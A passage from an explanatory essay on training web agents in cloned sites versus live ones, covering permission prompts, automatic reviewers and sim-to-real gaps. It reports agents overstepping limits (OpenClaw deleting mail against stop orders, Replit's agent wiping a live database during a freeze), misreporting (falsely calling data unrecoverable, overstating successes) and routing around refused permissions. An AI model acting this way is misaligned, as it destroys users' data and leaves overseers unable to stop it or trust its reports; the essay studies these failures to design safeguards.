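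Read-only practice fits Bradley's distinction fairly well. Google is hard to clone, but an agent can search it without changing much. Slack and Stripe, where an agent can do real damage, have interfaces that are easier to clone. A developer could therefore use the live web to train an agent to search, and replicas to train it to handle accounts. It is harder to choose between the two for the hotel site, because its cancellation rules are difficult to copy and an agent can't practise cancelling a booking just by reading pages.

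Test accounts allow a little more live practice. A developer who controls two email accounts can let an agent send messages from one to the other without bothering a stranger. This doesn't work on a booking site, because a reservation from a test account still takes up a real room.

For actions like these, the developer needs the site owner's help. Stripe offers a test mode in which developers can make payments with special card numbers and no money moves. A hotel company could do something similar with imaginary rooms, reset the accounts, and let a verifier read the database. But the agent would then be finishing its training in a simulation, though one run by the site's owner.

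## Fourth view: a real account needs limits that training cannot supply

Suppose a hotel company opened such a test version of its site, and an agent learned the software well enough to pass every test there. Supporters of the fourth view still wouldn't let it cancel a real booking on its own. They argue that acting on someone's account differs in kind from operating software, because it requires that person's permission and facts about their life, which practice can't supply.

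### One cancellation, twice

On the replica, a click on "Confirm cancellation" changes one field in the database from "active" to "cancelled", and a reset changes it back. The agent can do this 64 times, and the only lasting change is to its own weights.

With the same click on the real account, the agent might cancel a friend's prepaid reservation. The user and the friend are sharing the room, and each of them reserved it through the user's account. The friend has emailed the hotel to ask for a ground-floor room because of a bad knee. The agent could have canceled the user's own reservation instead, which is free to cancel until six that evening.

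The site notifies the hotel, which puts the ground-floor room back on sale, and another guest books it within the hour. The friend gets a cancellation notice and phones the user. By then it is past six, so the user can no longer cancel the other booking for free, and the clerk has no ground-floor room left to offer.

A typical verifier would still count this episode as a success, because only one Lisbon booking is gone.

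### What the replica leaves out

A developer can add some of the missing parts to a simulation, at least roughly:

| Missing from the replica | What a developer can simulate | What stays outside |
|---|---|---|
| Other people | A language model that plays the friend or the clerk | What this friend and this clerk will actually do |
| Money | Invented balances, fees and late refunds | A loss that somebody has to bear |
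| Irreversible actions | A rule that nothing can be undone within an episode | Harm that outlasts the reset |
| Unstated wishes and history | A synthetic inbox, and a simulated user who answers questions | What this user wants |
| Legal authority | Rules about who may cancel which booking | The user's consent, and responsibility for the result |

Financial losses and irreversible actions are the easiest to imitate. A verifier could subtract 0.01 from the reward for every euro the user loses, so a €300 mistake would lose the agent 3 points, far more than the 1 point it earns for finishing the task. The developer has to choose that exchange rate, though, and the same rate won't suit both a student and a corporate travel department. To imitate irreversibility, the developer only needs to build a replica without an undo button. The effects of a mistake then last until the end of the episode,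 which in principle is enough for the agent to learn from.

Unstated wishes are a problem even for a perfect replica. The argument that identical screens give identical results assumed that the score depended only on what the agent saw and did. Here it also depends on something the agent can't see. Imagine two users with identical accounts who type the same request, but one wants the first Lisbon booking cancelled and the other wants the second. The agent has the same information in both cases, so it cancels the first booking with the same probability *p*. If it always cancels exactly one, its average success rate is

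½*p* + ½(1 − *p*) = ½

whatever the value of *p*. More training on those screens can't raise it. If 70% of users wanted the first booking cancelled, an agent could learn that and be right 70% of the time, but no more. To do better it has to search the user's email or ask. A simulation can reward an agent for asking, but only the real user has the real answer.

Synthetic inboxes help somewhat, because an agent can practise looking for the friend's message about the ground-floor room. But they are usually small. The inbox in *CUA-Gym* has 81 emails, while a real account may hold years of mail, much of it out of date or contradictory.

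Authority is the hardest part to simulate. An agent that can predict a user's decisions with 99% accuracy still doesn't have the user's permission, just as an accountant who knows a client's wishes can't sign the client's cheques. A user can give permission in advance, for instance by telling the agent to cancel whichever booking is refundable, so the agent doesn't have to ask every time. But the permission has to come from the user, and somebody has to answer for the result. Ahmed (2026), in *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’*, reports the researcher Kate Crawford's complaint that technology companies escape responsibility by blaming the algorithm.

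### Payments, passwords and personal data

Chae and colleagues give their verifiers a query kit that excludes authentication and personal information as well as payments. They present this as a safeguard, since the same technique could help someone train agents to abuse accounts or scrape websites. They also advise other builders to clone sites only with permission and to limit how faithfully they reproduce sensitive procedures.

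The exclusion may be less complete than it sounds. The cloned sites have sign-up and login pages, and the coding agent's instructions specify a kit that covers authentication. But most of the tasks are harmless. In 28 of the 30 examples in the paper's appendix, the agent only has to look something up, such as the opening hours of a parking garage. In the other two, it saves products at Best Buy and fills a basket at U-Haul. None requires the agent to pay, cancel a booking or write to anyone.

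These choices are prudent and do little harm if the agent will only search for information, but they leave out much of what matters for an agent that acts on accounts. *WebHarbor* includes login workflows, so builders can go further. Chae and colleagues don't claim that their sites prepare an agent for real accounts, and they recommend "explicit safety evaluations before any real-world use".

### Summer Yue's inbox

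In February 2026, Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, tried the personal agent OpenClaw on her main inbox. She had used it for weeks on a small "toy inbox", where it suggested emails to archive or delete. She asked it to do the same on her main inbox and added, "don't action until I tell you to".

The agent began deleting mail anyway. The programmer Willison (2026) reposted her account with a description of her screenshot, which shows the agent running commands to move old mail to the trash, one of them labelled "Nuclear option". Between 6:00 and 6:03 p.m. she asked what it was doing, told it not to do that, and twice told it to stop. The agent carried on until she ran to the computer and shut it down. By then it had deleted hundreds of emails, according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*.

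She blamed compaction. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so when a session grows too long, the agent's software replaces the earlier part with a summary. Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* compares this to compressing a photograph, which loses some detail each time. The real inbox was big enough to trigger compaction, and in her view the summary left out the instruction to wait.

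That is plausible, but it is her own diagnosis and it leaves some things unexplained. She had earlier removed the instructions she could find that told the agent to be proactive, and she said she might have missed one. Compaction also can't fully explain why the agent ignored new messages telling it to stop. Readers told her that OpenClaw's built-in stop command is the word "stop" by itself, and none of the messages in the screenshot was just that word. The agent later admitted breaking her instruction and apologized, but a language model can produce a convincing apology whatever the cause.

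The incident provides little evidence about training, because she was using the toy inbox to test the agent, not to train it. It does show how a small imitation can give false confidence. But size is easy to imitate, and a synthetic inbox with 50,000 emails might well have triggered compaction too, without putting real mail at risk. Supporters of the first view can therefore reasonably cite the incident as an argument for better replicas.

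*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) cites the incident to show that an instruction in ordinary language is not necessarily an enforced boundary. If OpenClaw had been able to read the mail but not delete it, the agent could have lost the instruction without deleting any mail.

### Replit's deleted database

A coding agent had caused a similar accident in July 2025. Jason Lemkin, founder of the software-business community SaaStr, was building an app with an agent from the company Replit. After nine days, the agent deleted the app's live database, even though Lemkin had ordered a freeze on all changes. The database held records on 1,206 executives and nearly 1,200 companies. According to SaaStr, the agent's instructions included eleven warnings in capital letters.

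The agent then said that the data was beyond recovery, which was false. Fortune (2025) reported that Lemkin got it back manually.

The agent could reach the live data because Replit apps at the time used one database for both development and real customers. Lemkin had assumed there were two. The agent had no separate place to experiment, which is an argument for simulated environments.

Replit responded mainly with limits. Its chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced that the company would separate the two databases, improve its rollback system and add a mode in which the agent could plan but not change anything. According to Replit's current documentation, the agent can't modify the live database and reads from a copy instead. Changes to the live database's structure take effect when the user publishes a new version. Replit flags any that could remove data and waits for the user's approval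 before applying them.

An agent with more practice at obeying code freezes might have left the database alone, but neither Replit nor Lemkin published a comparison that tests this. Training could only have made the deletion less likely, whereas an agent without write access can't delete the live data even if it ignores every instruction, unless Replit's own controls fail.

### Limits at the moment of action

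Supporters of the fourth view want checks that work even when the agent's judgement fails. Google Research's *Open and Emergent Problems in Agentic Privacy and Security*, from October 2026, calls for agents that understand what is appropriate in a given context, and also for constraints on those agents.

Google's Chrome browser has several such checks. Its auto browse feature can schedule appointments, file expense reports and manage subscriptions, according to Google's *The new era of browsing*. Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, lists the points at which the agent should stop for the user:

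- before it opens certain sensitive sites, such as those for banking or medical records
- before it signs in with a saved password, which the model can't see directly
- before it completes a purchase, makes a payment, sends a message or does anything else with serious consequences

Chrome checks for sensitive sites against a fixed list rather than relying on a model's judgement. The last of the three checks is less certain, because the software has to recognize that an action is serious, and Parker says only that the agent "will try to pause". A hotel cancellation is neither a purchase nor a message, and a hotel site probably isn't on the list. Chrome would therefore probably ask about the Lisbon booking only if it recognized that cancelling it was serious.

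Chrome also has a second model review each action the agent proposes. This reviewer is given a description of the action but not the web page itself, which protects it from prompt injection, text planted in a page to hijack an agent. But the reviewer will also miss anything on the page that the description leaves out, such as a "non-refundable" notice.

Narrow permissions can prevent some mistakes without any need to ask the user. An agent that sorts mail doesn't need permission to delete it, and an agent that books trains can use a payment card with a low limit. Chrome's design limits an agent to websites relevant to its task, and separates those it may only read from those where it may also click and type. The first version was simpler and had no read-only group.

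Permissions are harder to narrow when an agent works through a browser, because it has the user's login and can do almost anything the user can. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) tried five commercial agents in May and June. ChatGPT's chat mode asked for approval of every action its permissions covered, and they found no way to approve actions in advance. Its agent mode, which controls a remote browser, gave them no way to set permissions. None of the 21 research designs they reviewed fully combined little work for the user, precisely defined rules and enforcement by ordinary code.

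Sorting actions by consequence is difficult too. Yan built a filter that uses a language model to label an agent's tools by what they can do, such as spend, send or delete, so that a user can ban a whole category. In a simulation of such bans, the filter missed 14% of the tools it should have blocked. Yan concluded that it wasn't reliable enough to be a security boundary by itself.

Drafts and undo periods let the agent do more of the work. The agent can write an email or fill in a cancellation form and leave the user to send or submit it. An undo period lets the action go ahead but gives the user time to reverse it. Replit, for example, keeps a removed live database for seven days. Users still have to know what an undo feature covers, since Replit's ordinary rollback doesn't automatically restore the live database.

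Undo works best on data that one company controls. It can't make people forget a message they have read. Bloomberg Law's *AI Agent Goes Rogue, Spamming OpenClaw User With 500 Messages* (2026) reports that after the software engineer Chris Boyd gave OpenClaw access to iMessage, it sent more than 500 messages to him and his wife and also spammed random contacts. A booking site could offer a real undo period by waiting an hour before telling the hotel about a cancellation. But only the site's owner can add that delay, and the hotel would lose an hour in which it could resell the room.

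### Approving without reading

A confirmation helps only if the user reads it and notices the mistake. Yan tested this with 113 people who didn't work in software. They supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions involving email, travel and purchases. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for.

People in one group approved or refused each action. In a second group, a model handled some actions automatically and referred the rest, including all seven unrequested ones, to the user. People in a third group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data. The table shows how often people in the first and third groups approved the unrequested actions when the agent asked.

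| Unrequested action | Asked about everything | Asked under standing rules |
|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 100% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% | 61% |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 35% | 59% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 65% |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 21% | 48% |
| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 32% | 61% |
| Read private messages | 35% | 74% |
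| **All seven** | **40%** | **67%** |

The 40% figure may overstate people's carelessness, since many users would welcome a call to the airport. Excluding that call lowers the figure to 32%, which is still a lot of unwanted actions.

Standing rules were meant to reduce the burden, but people set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask", which postponed most of the decisions. They then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they saw. Part of the gap in the table is a selection effect, because people who chose "never" for a category saw no prompts about it. Selection can't explain the whole gap, because even counting automatic refusals, the group with rules blocked only about 40% of unrequested actions, compared with 60% for the group that reviewed every action by hand.

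Nobody's own money or messages were at stake, so people might be more careful with a real account. But the session took about 11 minutes, and people might be less careful after months of prompts.

Evidence from coding agents suggests that users become less careful as they approve more prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of the approved commands are probably safe, so Anthropic ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% refused it. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% once they had seen 50 or more prompts. An automatic reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands.

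Anthropic used these results to justify a change to its own product, and the testers weren't working on their own code. But outside research also finds problems with approval. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt showed a command without explaining what it would do to the files.

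Asking users to confirm every cancellation can waste a lot of effort. The agent in the earlier example makes about 100 mistakes in 100,000 cancellation requests. Confirmations would catch about 60 of those mistakes if users were as alert as the people in Yan's first group, or about 14 if they were like Anthropic's testers. Users would see about 1,700 or 7,400 prompts for each mistake caught. They would reasonably conclude that the prompts were nearly always unnecessary and stop reading them.

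### Fewer and better questions

The agent could ask less often. Suppose it could pick out the riskiest 5% of cancellations, such as those with a fee or another guest's name, and these included 80 of the 100 mistakes. If users caught 60% of those mistakes, 5,000 prompts would prevent 48 mistakes, or one for about every 104 prompts. The agent would have to recognize risky cases, and training in a simulation might improve its ability to do so, so training and limits can support each other.

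People also seem to pay more attention to some approval requests than others. Anthropic's users reject 39% of the plans its coding agent presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Users probably reject some of those plans because they want a better one, not because they have safety concerns. Still, a plan shows what the agent is trying to achieve, which a single command often doesn't.

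*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) argues that approval requests should show an action's consequences, because the action itself may not contain the information a user needs. Suppose the agent asks to cancel one of two Lisbon bookings because they are duplicates, and the user agrees. Later, after compaction, the agent asks to cancel the remaining booking because its notes still mention a duplicate. Each request looks reasonable alone, but a user who approves both has nowhere to stay. A better prompt for the second request would read, "This is your last booking in Lisbon for those nights."

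A refusal also has to stop the agent from doing the same thing another way. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, one person described refusing several permission requests, after which the agent found another way to continue. If a user refuses to let an agent cancel a booking, but the refusal blocks only the "Cancel" button, the agent might still email the hotel and ask the clerk to cancel it.

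Companies are also replacing many of these questions with automatic review. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it would make such a reviewer the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on its individual and team plans. The reviewer allows safe actions and blocks risky ones, and the agent then looks for another way. Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems. A reviewer can recognize a command that would be dangerous for almost anyone, such as deleting a whole inbox. But cancelling one of two Lisbon bookings looks harmless, and a reviewer without information about the friend's knee has no basis for stopping the agent from cancelling the wrong one.

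## How much skill survives the move to live sites?

Skill is fairly easy to measure, unlike permission or responsibility. A developer can train an agent in a simulation, run it on live sites and count the successes. The results can be used to test the first three views against each other. A simple calculation also shows how much a small error in a replica could matter.

### How small errors add up

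Suppose that at each step of an episode, the replica responds differently from the real site with probability at most *e*. An agent that takes *H* steps avoids every difference with probability at least (1 − *e*)^*H*. The chance that it meets at least one is therefore at most

1 − (1 − *e*)^*H*

The change in the agent's success rate can't exceed this number either. The agent behaves the same way on both sites until they differ, so only episodes where it encounters a difference can change the success rate.

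With *e* = 1% and *H* = 50, the gap is at most 39.5 percentage points. An agent that cancels the right booking in 90% of episodes on the replica might therefore do so in only about 50% on the live site. To guarantee a gap of at most 5 points over 50 steps, the replica could be wrong at only about one step in 1,000.

Theorists call this kind of result a simulation lemma. It goes back to *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (Kearns and Singh, 2002). *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) gives a version that, like the argument above, compares whole episodes. Adding up the errors gives *H* × *e*, which is 50 points for 50 steps and an impossible 200 points for 200 steps. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) instead tracks how much the two sets of possible outcomes still overlap. At least a fraction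 1 − *e* of the overlap remains after each step, which leads to the formula above.

The limit applies to one fixed agent. Training also selects an agent, and the one that performs best on the replica may not be the best on the real site. Lobel and Parr show that the selected agent can fall short of the real site's best agent by up to twice the limit, or 79 points in this example.

The calculation assumes that both sites start in the same state, can show the same screens, offer the same actions and use the same test of success. The last assumption often fails. Raters judged 24% of the VeriEnv verifiers they inspected to be wrong. If a verifier gave the wrong verdict on 24% of otherwise identical episodes, the limit would rise from 39.5 to 54 points.

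The error rate *e* also has to hold at every step the agent might take. A replica could match 99 pages out of 100 but still respond wrongly whenever the agent presses "Confirm cancellation". The formula gives no guarantee in that case, because *e* is 100% at that step.

In practice the loss is usually much smaller than the limit, which assumes that every difference makes the agent fail. An agent can ignore an unfamiliar advertisement or click again after an error. If only one difference in ten affected the result, the limit in the example would fall to about 5 points.

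The formula isn't useful for invented environments. A made-up hotel site never shows the same screen as a real one, so *e* is 100% from the first step. Yet the Weblica project found that agents that practised on made-up sites improved on real ones. The theory explains why long tasks are riskier than short ones, but experiments are needed to measure how much skill carries over to real sites.

### Four kinds of gap

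The four kinds of gap that Liu and colleagues describe are a useful guide to what those experiments should vary. Robotics engineers have met all four, and most of their remedies have a counterpart in software:

| Gap | What differs | Example in software | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observation | What the agent sees | A speech transcript garbles the user's request | Vary the wording and appearance during training |
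| Action | What the agent can do | Two tools share a name, and one has no description | Check each action before carrying it out |
| Transition | What happens next | A service returns only part of the data | Add timeouts and partial failures to training |
| Reward | What counts as success | A tool charges a hidden fee | Include costs and delays in the reward |

Only the observation and transition gaps count toward *e*. A replica with a tiny *e* could still have an action gap, which breaks the assumption that both sites offer the same actions, or a reward gap, which breaks the assumption that they use the same test of success.

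A model that scores well under familiar conditions may still do much worse under new ones. In the test of tool calls in several languages that Liu and colleagues cite, Granite 4.0-H-Small made the fewest errors in English, at 4%, but its error rate in Chinese was 40.5%. GPT-5 made more errors in English than most of the five models but the fewest in Chinese.

*StressWeb* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 149 tasks across 10 websites built for the study. The models attempted the same tasks on a clean version of each site and on six disturbed versions. The scores below are the average share of checkpoints the models passed, where a checkpoint is a milestone such as filling in a form correctly.

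| Version of the site | Checkpoints passed |
|---|---|
| Clean | 54% |
| Hidden and decoy elements in the page's code | 50% |
| Text resized, and elements tilted or moved | 46% |
| Actions fail at random 35% of the time | 46% |
| Pop-up windows interrupt the task | 43% |
| Some buttons need a double click, and the page says so | 31% |
| Some buttons need a double click, with no notice | 26% |

Computer science graduate students passed every checkpoint on every version, so the disturbances didn't make the tasks impossible. The students averaged 7 steps on the clean sites and never more than about 10 on the others. The models averaged 49 to 80 steps even on the clean sites.

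The double click hurt performance the most because the page looked normal but a familiar action had a different result. Many agents kept repeating the action that no longer worked. GPT-5.2's average episode grew from 66 steps to 96, close to the limit of 100.

The error formula can be very pessimistic, as the random failures show. With *e* at 35%, it allows a loss of up to 95 points in seven steps, but the models lost 8, presumably because they often noticed that a click had failed and tried again.

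*StressWeb* is itself a simulation, and few real sites lose a third of all clicks, so it is better evidence of which disturbances harm agents' performance most than of how often agents fail on live sites. The models it tested date from 2025, so newer agents may handle these disturbances better.

### Results on live sites

Two common tests use live websites. WebVoyager has 643 tasks on 15 popular sites, and Online-Mind2Web has 300 tasks on more than 100. Three projects trained agents in simulations and then ran them on one or both:

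| Training | Live test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chae and colleagues, Qwen model | Online-Mind2Web | 13.2% | 20.5% |
| Chae and colleagues, Llama model | Online-Mind2Web | 11.4% | 24.6% |
| *Fara-1.5* | Four WebVoyager sites | 73.4% | 83.4% |
| Pandya and colleagues | WebVoyager | 66.5% | 71.5% |
| Pandya and colleagues | Online-Mind2Web | 40.5% | 43.4% |

Every score rose, but the size of the gains isn't comparable across projects, because the models, judges and excluded tasks differ.

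Chae and colleagues trained two small models on VeriEnv clones of 97 websites, none of which appeared in the test. They dropped 80 of the test's 300 tasks, saying that some sites block agents. Of the remaining 220, the Qwen model completed 45 after training, up from 29, and the Llama model completed 54, up from 25. Both models learned by imitating their own successful attempts, not through full reinforcement learning.

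Training on ADP, which pools existing collections of agent data, brought the Llama model to 53 successes, one fewer than training on the clones did. Chae and colleagues attribute this result to overlap between ADP's examples and the test. On the Qwen model, ADP reduced successes from 29 to 25, so the clones were at least more consistent.

*Fara-1.5* tested the first view more directly by training an agent on replicas of four sites it would later use (Allrecipes, Apple, Hugging Face and GitHub). The researchers fine-tuned a 9-billion-parameter model on examples of agents using the replicas, and its success rate on the live sites rose by 10 points. The comparison model had trained on only a small amount of data from other environments, so some of the gain may come from having more examples.

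Pandya and colleagues built the twelve Echoverse environments. In their best-known result, a model's average score on fourteen tests in their own simulated environments rose from 36.5% to 67.1%. On live sites, the same model gained 5.0 points on WebVoyager and 2.9 on Online-Mind2Web. They had expected small gains, because their environments mostly train agents to change data behind a login, while the live tests mostly involve reading public pages.

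The choice of browser affected WebVoyager scores about three times as much as this training did. Pandya and colleagues ran the live tests through a hosted browser that avoids many of the blocks sites impose on traffic from data centres. Without it, the untrained model scored 50.9% instead of 66.5%.

Published success rates may also overstate how well an agent would work for a user, because they can exclude tasks that sites blocked. In the *WebHarbor* experiments, bot detection blocked about 38% of Online-Mind2Web tasks. The best agent trained on the WebHarbor replicas scored 70.4% after the researchers excluded invalid attempts, but it would have scored roughly 44% if blocked tasks counted as failures. An agent working in a user's own browser may be blocked less often.

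### Practice on replicas compared with live practice

*WebHarbor*, released in November 2026, includes the closest thing to a direct test of the first view against the third. Another team had built an agent, OpenWebRL, by further training a 4-billion-parameter model on live sites. The *WebHarbor* researchers trained the same starting model on replicas instead. Both agents learned through a form of GRPO, with GPT-4.1 judging their final answers. OpenWebRL trained on 2,102 tasks across 704 websites, while the other agent trained on 2,288 tasks across 123 replicas, many of which required a login.

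| Test | Starting model | After live practice | After replica practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager (live) | 60.2% | 74.1% | 81.2% |
| Online-Mind2Web (live) | 47.0% | 67.0% | 70.4% |
| WebArena (simulated) | 26.1% | 20.4% | 28.8% |
| *WebHarbor*'s own test (simulated) | 29.1% | 19.7% | 30.0% |

The agent that practised on replicas won both live tests. Its lead was larger on WebVoyager, even though the researchers had kept all 15 of that test's sites out of its training, so it can't have won there by memorizing copies of them.

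The size of the replica-trained agent's lead is less certain. The live scores for the other two models come from the OpenWebRL team's own report, and the sites or the excluded attempts may have differed. On 128 information-finding tasks that all three models could attempt, the replica-trained agent beat the starting model by 15.1 points, compared with 23.4 in the table. The two trained agents also practised different tasks, so better tasks could explain some of the lead. The researchers trained only one model this way.

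The agent that had practised on live sites did worse than the starting model on the simulated tests, which include many tasks that change stored data. This weakness largely doesn't show up in the live tests. A likely reason for it is that the agent's training tasks came from WebGym, where most of the published examples only ask for information. The agent may have become better at finding answers and worse at completing forms.

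Practice on replicas avoided that decline but added little on *WebHarbor*'s own test. The trained agent's success rate was 30.0% by the database check, less than a point above the starting model's. The scores from an AI judge were higher and rose more, from 35.5% to 41.5%. The training reward may partly explain the difference, because GPT-4.1 judged the agent's final response without checking the database. An agent trained this way can learn to report a cancellation convincingly without getting much better at cancelling.

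*WebHarbor* also provides a rare measurement of the gap *G*. Four agents worked on the live WebVoyager sites and on replicas of the same sites, and all four scored higher on the replicas:

| Agent | Replicas | Live sites | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 74.7% | 55.9% | 18.8 points |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 62.8% | 52.6% | 10.2 points |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 76.4% | 66.4% | 10.0 points |
| Orchard-4B | 78.5% | 74.1% | 4.4 points |

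The researchers attribute the gap to changes to the live sites and restrictions on access, so it doesn't only reflect lost skill. The agents ranked in the same order on the replicas and the live sites. Based on this small sample, a developer could use replicas to choose the best agent, but would mislead users by quoting its replica score as the success rate to expect on live sites.

### Shallow, deep and broken environments

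The quality of a simulated environment can determine whether practice helps at all. Pandya and colleagues made shallow and deep versions of the training for two live sites, Allrecipes and Hugging Face. The shallow version had short, self-contained tasks. In the deep version, an early action changed what the agent could do later, just as choosing dates changes which hotel rooms are available.

| Live site | No site-specific training | Shallow training | Deep training |
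|---|---|---|---|
| Allrecipes | 80.0% | 75.0% | 85.0% |
| Hugging Face | 48.0% | 48.0% | 65.0% |

The agent learned bad habits from shallow practice, such as repeating an action that had done nothing, because the easy tasks never penalized those habits. With deep training, it ran out of steps on 9 of the 37 Hugging Face tasks, down from 15. The samples are small, and the 17-point gain on Hugging Face amounts to about six tasks. Still, both versions covered the same subject matter, so familiarity with the site can't explain the difference.

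More practice in the same environments soon stopped helping on live sites. When Pandya and colleagues increased the training examples from 6,400 to 20,000, scores in the simulated environments kept rising slowly, but the live WebVoyager score rose only from 54.8% to 55.6%, and the Online-Mind2Web score fell from 40.1% to 37.2%. A developer tracking only the simulated scores would have missed this. Adding more kinds of environment continued to help on WebVoyager.

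Practice with a single control could also carry over to live sites. Pandya and colleagues built two environments just for date pickers and search filters, which they displayed in many forms. Without the hosted browser, training in both raised the Online-Mind2Web score from 29.5% to 34.3%. The gain supports the second view, because neither environment copied a particular website.

Even a detailed replica can contain a fault that makes an agent fail when it does everything right. In EchoStay, the lodging replica, a broken guest-count control silently prevented some bookings. Repairing it raised the share of affected bookings that anyone could complete from 48% to 78%. After a round of repairs to the environment, its tasks and its verifiers, a model trained on the new version scored 38.5% on EchoStay tasks, while a model trained on the old one scored 16.2%.

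*Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) studied such faults in 500 synthetic websites. Only 48.6% of the tasks were possible on the sites as a language model first wrote them. The researchers found the faults with fixed checks and AI reviewers, then prioritized repairs partly by each fault's severity and the number of pages and tasks it affected. After the repairs, 94.8% of the tasks were possible, and people's success rate rose from 36.9% to 91.4%.

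They then trained a tiny agent with fewer than 10 million parameters and tested it on three established benchmarks. All three are simulations, so these results don't show how the agent would do on live sites.

| Training | WebArena subset | WebShop | MiniWoB++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrepaired sites | 12.4% | 29.6% | 38.9% |
| Repaired sites, reward only at the end | 14.7% | 37.2% | 48.5% |
| Repaired sites, with partial credit | 18.6% | 43.8% | 55.4% |

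The full method also awarded partial credit for progress, which the middle row leaves out. With a reward only at the end, agents trained on repaired sites gained 2.3 points on WebArena, which is within the margin of error, and 7.6 to 9.6 points on the other two benchmarks.

Some of the less common faults did more harm than the most common ones. Zhang and colleagues put individual faults back into working sites and retrained the agent. Errors in content, such as a price listed as "TBD", often did little harm. A missing submit button did much more harm, because every attempt at the task then failed and the agent learned from failures it couldn't have avoided. A builder with limited time should therefore make sure a cancellation form works before correcting hotel descriptions.

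### The first three views after these tests

The evidence supports the first view as a claim about training. Agents that practised on replicas improved on live sites, and in the *WebHarbor* comparison they improved more than an agent that practised on live sites. *WebHarbor*'s own figures are inconsistent with the stronger claim that a good replica gives the same results as the real site, since results on the two differed by 4 to 19 points.

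The second view, that realism doesn't matter, also has support. The date pickers and filters didn't come from any real site, and *WebHarbor*'s agent scored 21 points above the starting model on WebVoyager even though its training included no replicas of that test's sites. But the failures of shallow and broken environments limit this claim. An invented hotel site can have any name and layout, as long as its submit button works and a cancelled booking stays cancelled.

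For finding information, these results count against the third view's claim that training *has* to finish on live sites. They don't show whether a short live stage would help an agent already trained on replicas, because none of these projects tried one. Mao and colleagues' WebShop experiments suggest that it might help.

The live tests can't settle the dispute for tasks that change an account. Of the 139 Online-Mind2Web tasks that all three agents in the *WebHarbor* comparison could attempt, 128 only required finding information. The evidence about bookings, purchases and account settings comes almost entirely from simulations. It also comes mostly from small models, and the gains may not carry over to frontier models, which perform far better. GPT-6 Astra passed 86.7% of *WebHarbor*'s test, compared with 30.0% for the agent trained on *WebHarbor*'s replicas.

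### What a success rate leaves out

A success rate doesn't show how serious the failures are. Suppose one agent handles 100 cancellation requests, gets 80 right and gives up on the other 20. A second agent gets 90 right and cancels the wrong trip in the other 10. The second agent scores 10 points higher, but many users would prefer the first because they lose only time when it fails.

An agent can also fail without the user knowing. Bai and colleagues found that agents overstated how many tasks they had completed, even on clean sites. Under the worst disturbances, they claimed up to 5.3 times as many successes as they achieved. A user who is wrongly told that a hotel booking has been cancelled may not find out until the hotel charges for the room.

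Developers can define success more strictly. In the browser tests by Hashmi and colleagues, a form counted as a success only if the agent had left protected fields unchanged, avoided forbidden buttons and reviewed its work where the task required it. But an agent that never submits the form still gets the same zero as one that submits it with a protected field changed.

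## Do careful habits survive when mistakes start to cost?

An agent learns caution the way it learns to use a date picker, from whatever the verifier rewards. Simulated training can easily reward haste instead. If the verifier checks only that the right booking ended up cancelled, how the agent got there doesn't affect its score. And because a reset undoes every mistake, a reckless failure is penalized no more than a cautious one.

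### What training does to an agent that asks

Suppose the user doesn't mention which Lisbon booking to cancel, the verifier accepts only one of them, and the environment has no simulated user to answer questions. In a group of eight attempts, three cancel the accepted booking, three cancel the other one, and two stop to ask. The formula for GRPO, the training method described earlier, gives these advantages:

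| What the agent does | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Cancels the accepted booking | 1 | +1.29 |
| Cancels the other booking | 0 | −0.77 |
| Asks which one to cancel | 0 | −0.77 |

Training discourages the question exactly as strongly as the wrong cancellation. After enough rounds the agent will stop asking and guess.

A developer can change this by adding a simulated user who answers questions, so that asking leads to the right booking every time and guessing only half the time. The developer can also penalize harm. If a wrong cancellation scores −5, guessing scores −2 on average, so the agent does better to ask even if nobody replies.

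The agent's instructions also affect which habits it learns. *Lost in Recovery* (2026) reproduces the prompt given to a GPT-5.4 agent on OSWorld, the test of desktop tasks. The prompt includes the line "You can act without asking for confirmation." That is sensible in a test with no user present, but an agent trained under the same instruction would get no practice at deciding when to ask.

### Two agents and one cancelled booking

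Suppose the account also holds a fourth reservation, in Madrid. Two agents cancel the duplicate in Lisbon, but one of them first opens the other three bookings and alters each of them:

| Booking | Careful agent | Careless agent |
|---|---|---|
| Lisbon, duplicate | Cancelled | Cancelled |
| Lisbon, to keep | Unchanged | Breakfast added |
| Porto | Unchanged | Arrival moved by a day |
| Madrid | Unchanged | Guest's phone number deleted |
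| **Score from a final-state check** | **1** | **1** |
| **Score from a whole-database comparison** | **1** | **0** |

The final-state check reads only the duplicate's status, which is "cancelled" in both cases. Since the scores are equal, training reinforces the careless agent's extra changes along with the cancellation. The whole-database comparison, which *WebHarbor*'s verifiers also use, checks snapshots from before and after the episode and detects all three extra changes.

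Snapshots still miss any damage that an agent undoes before it finishes, as in the earlier example of the deleted and recreated shop product. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) avoids this problem by logging every successful change as it happens. It defines the "collateral damage" of an episode τ as

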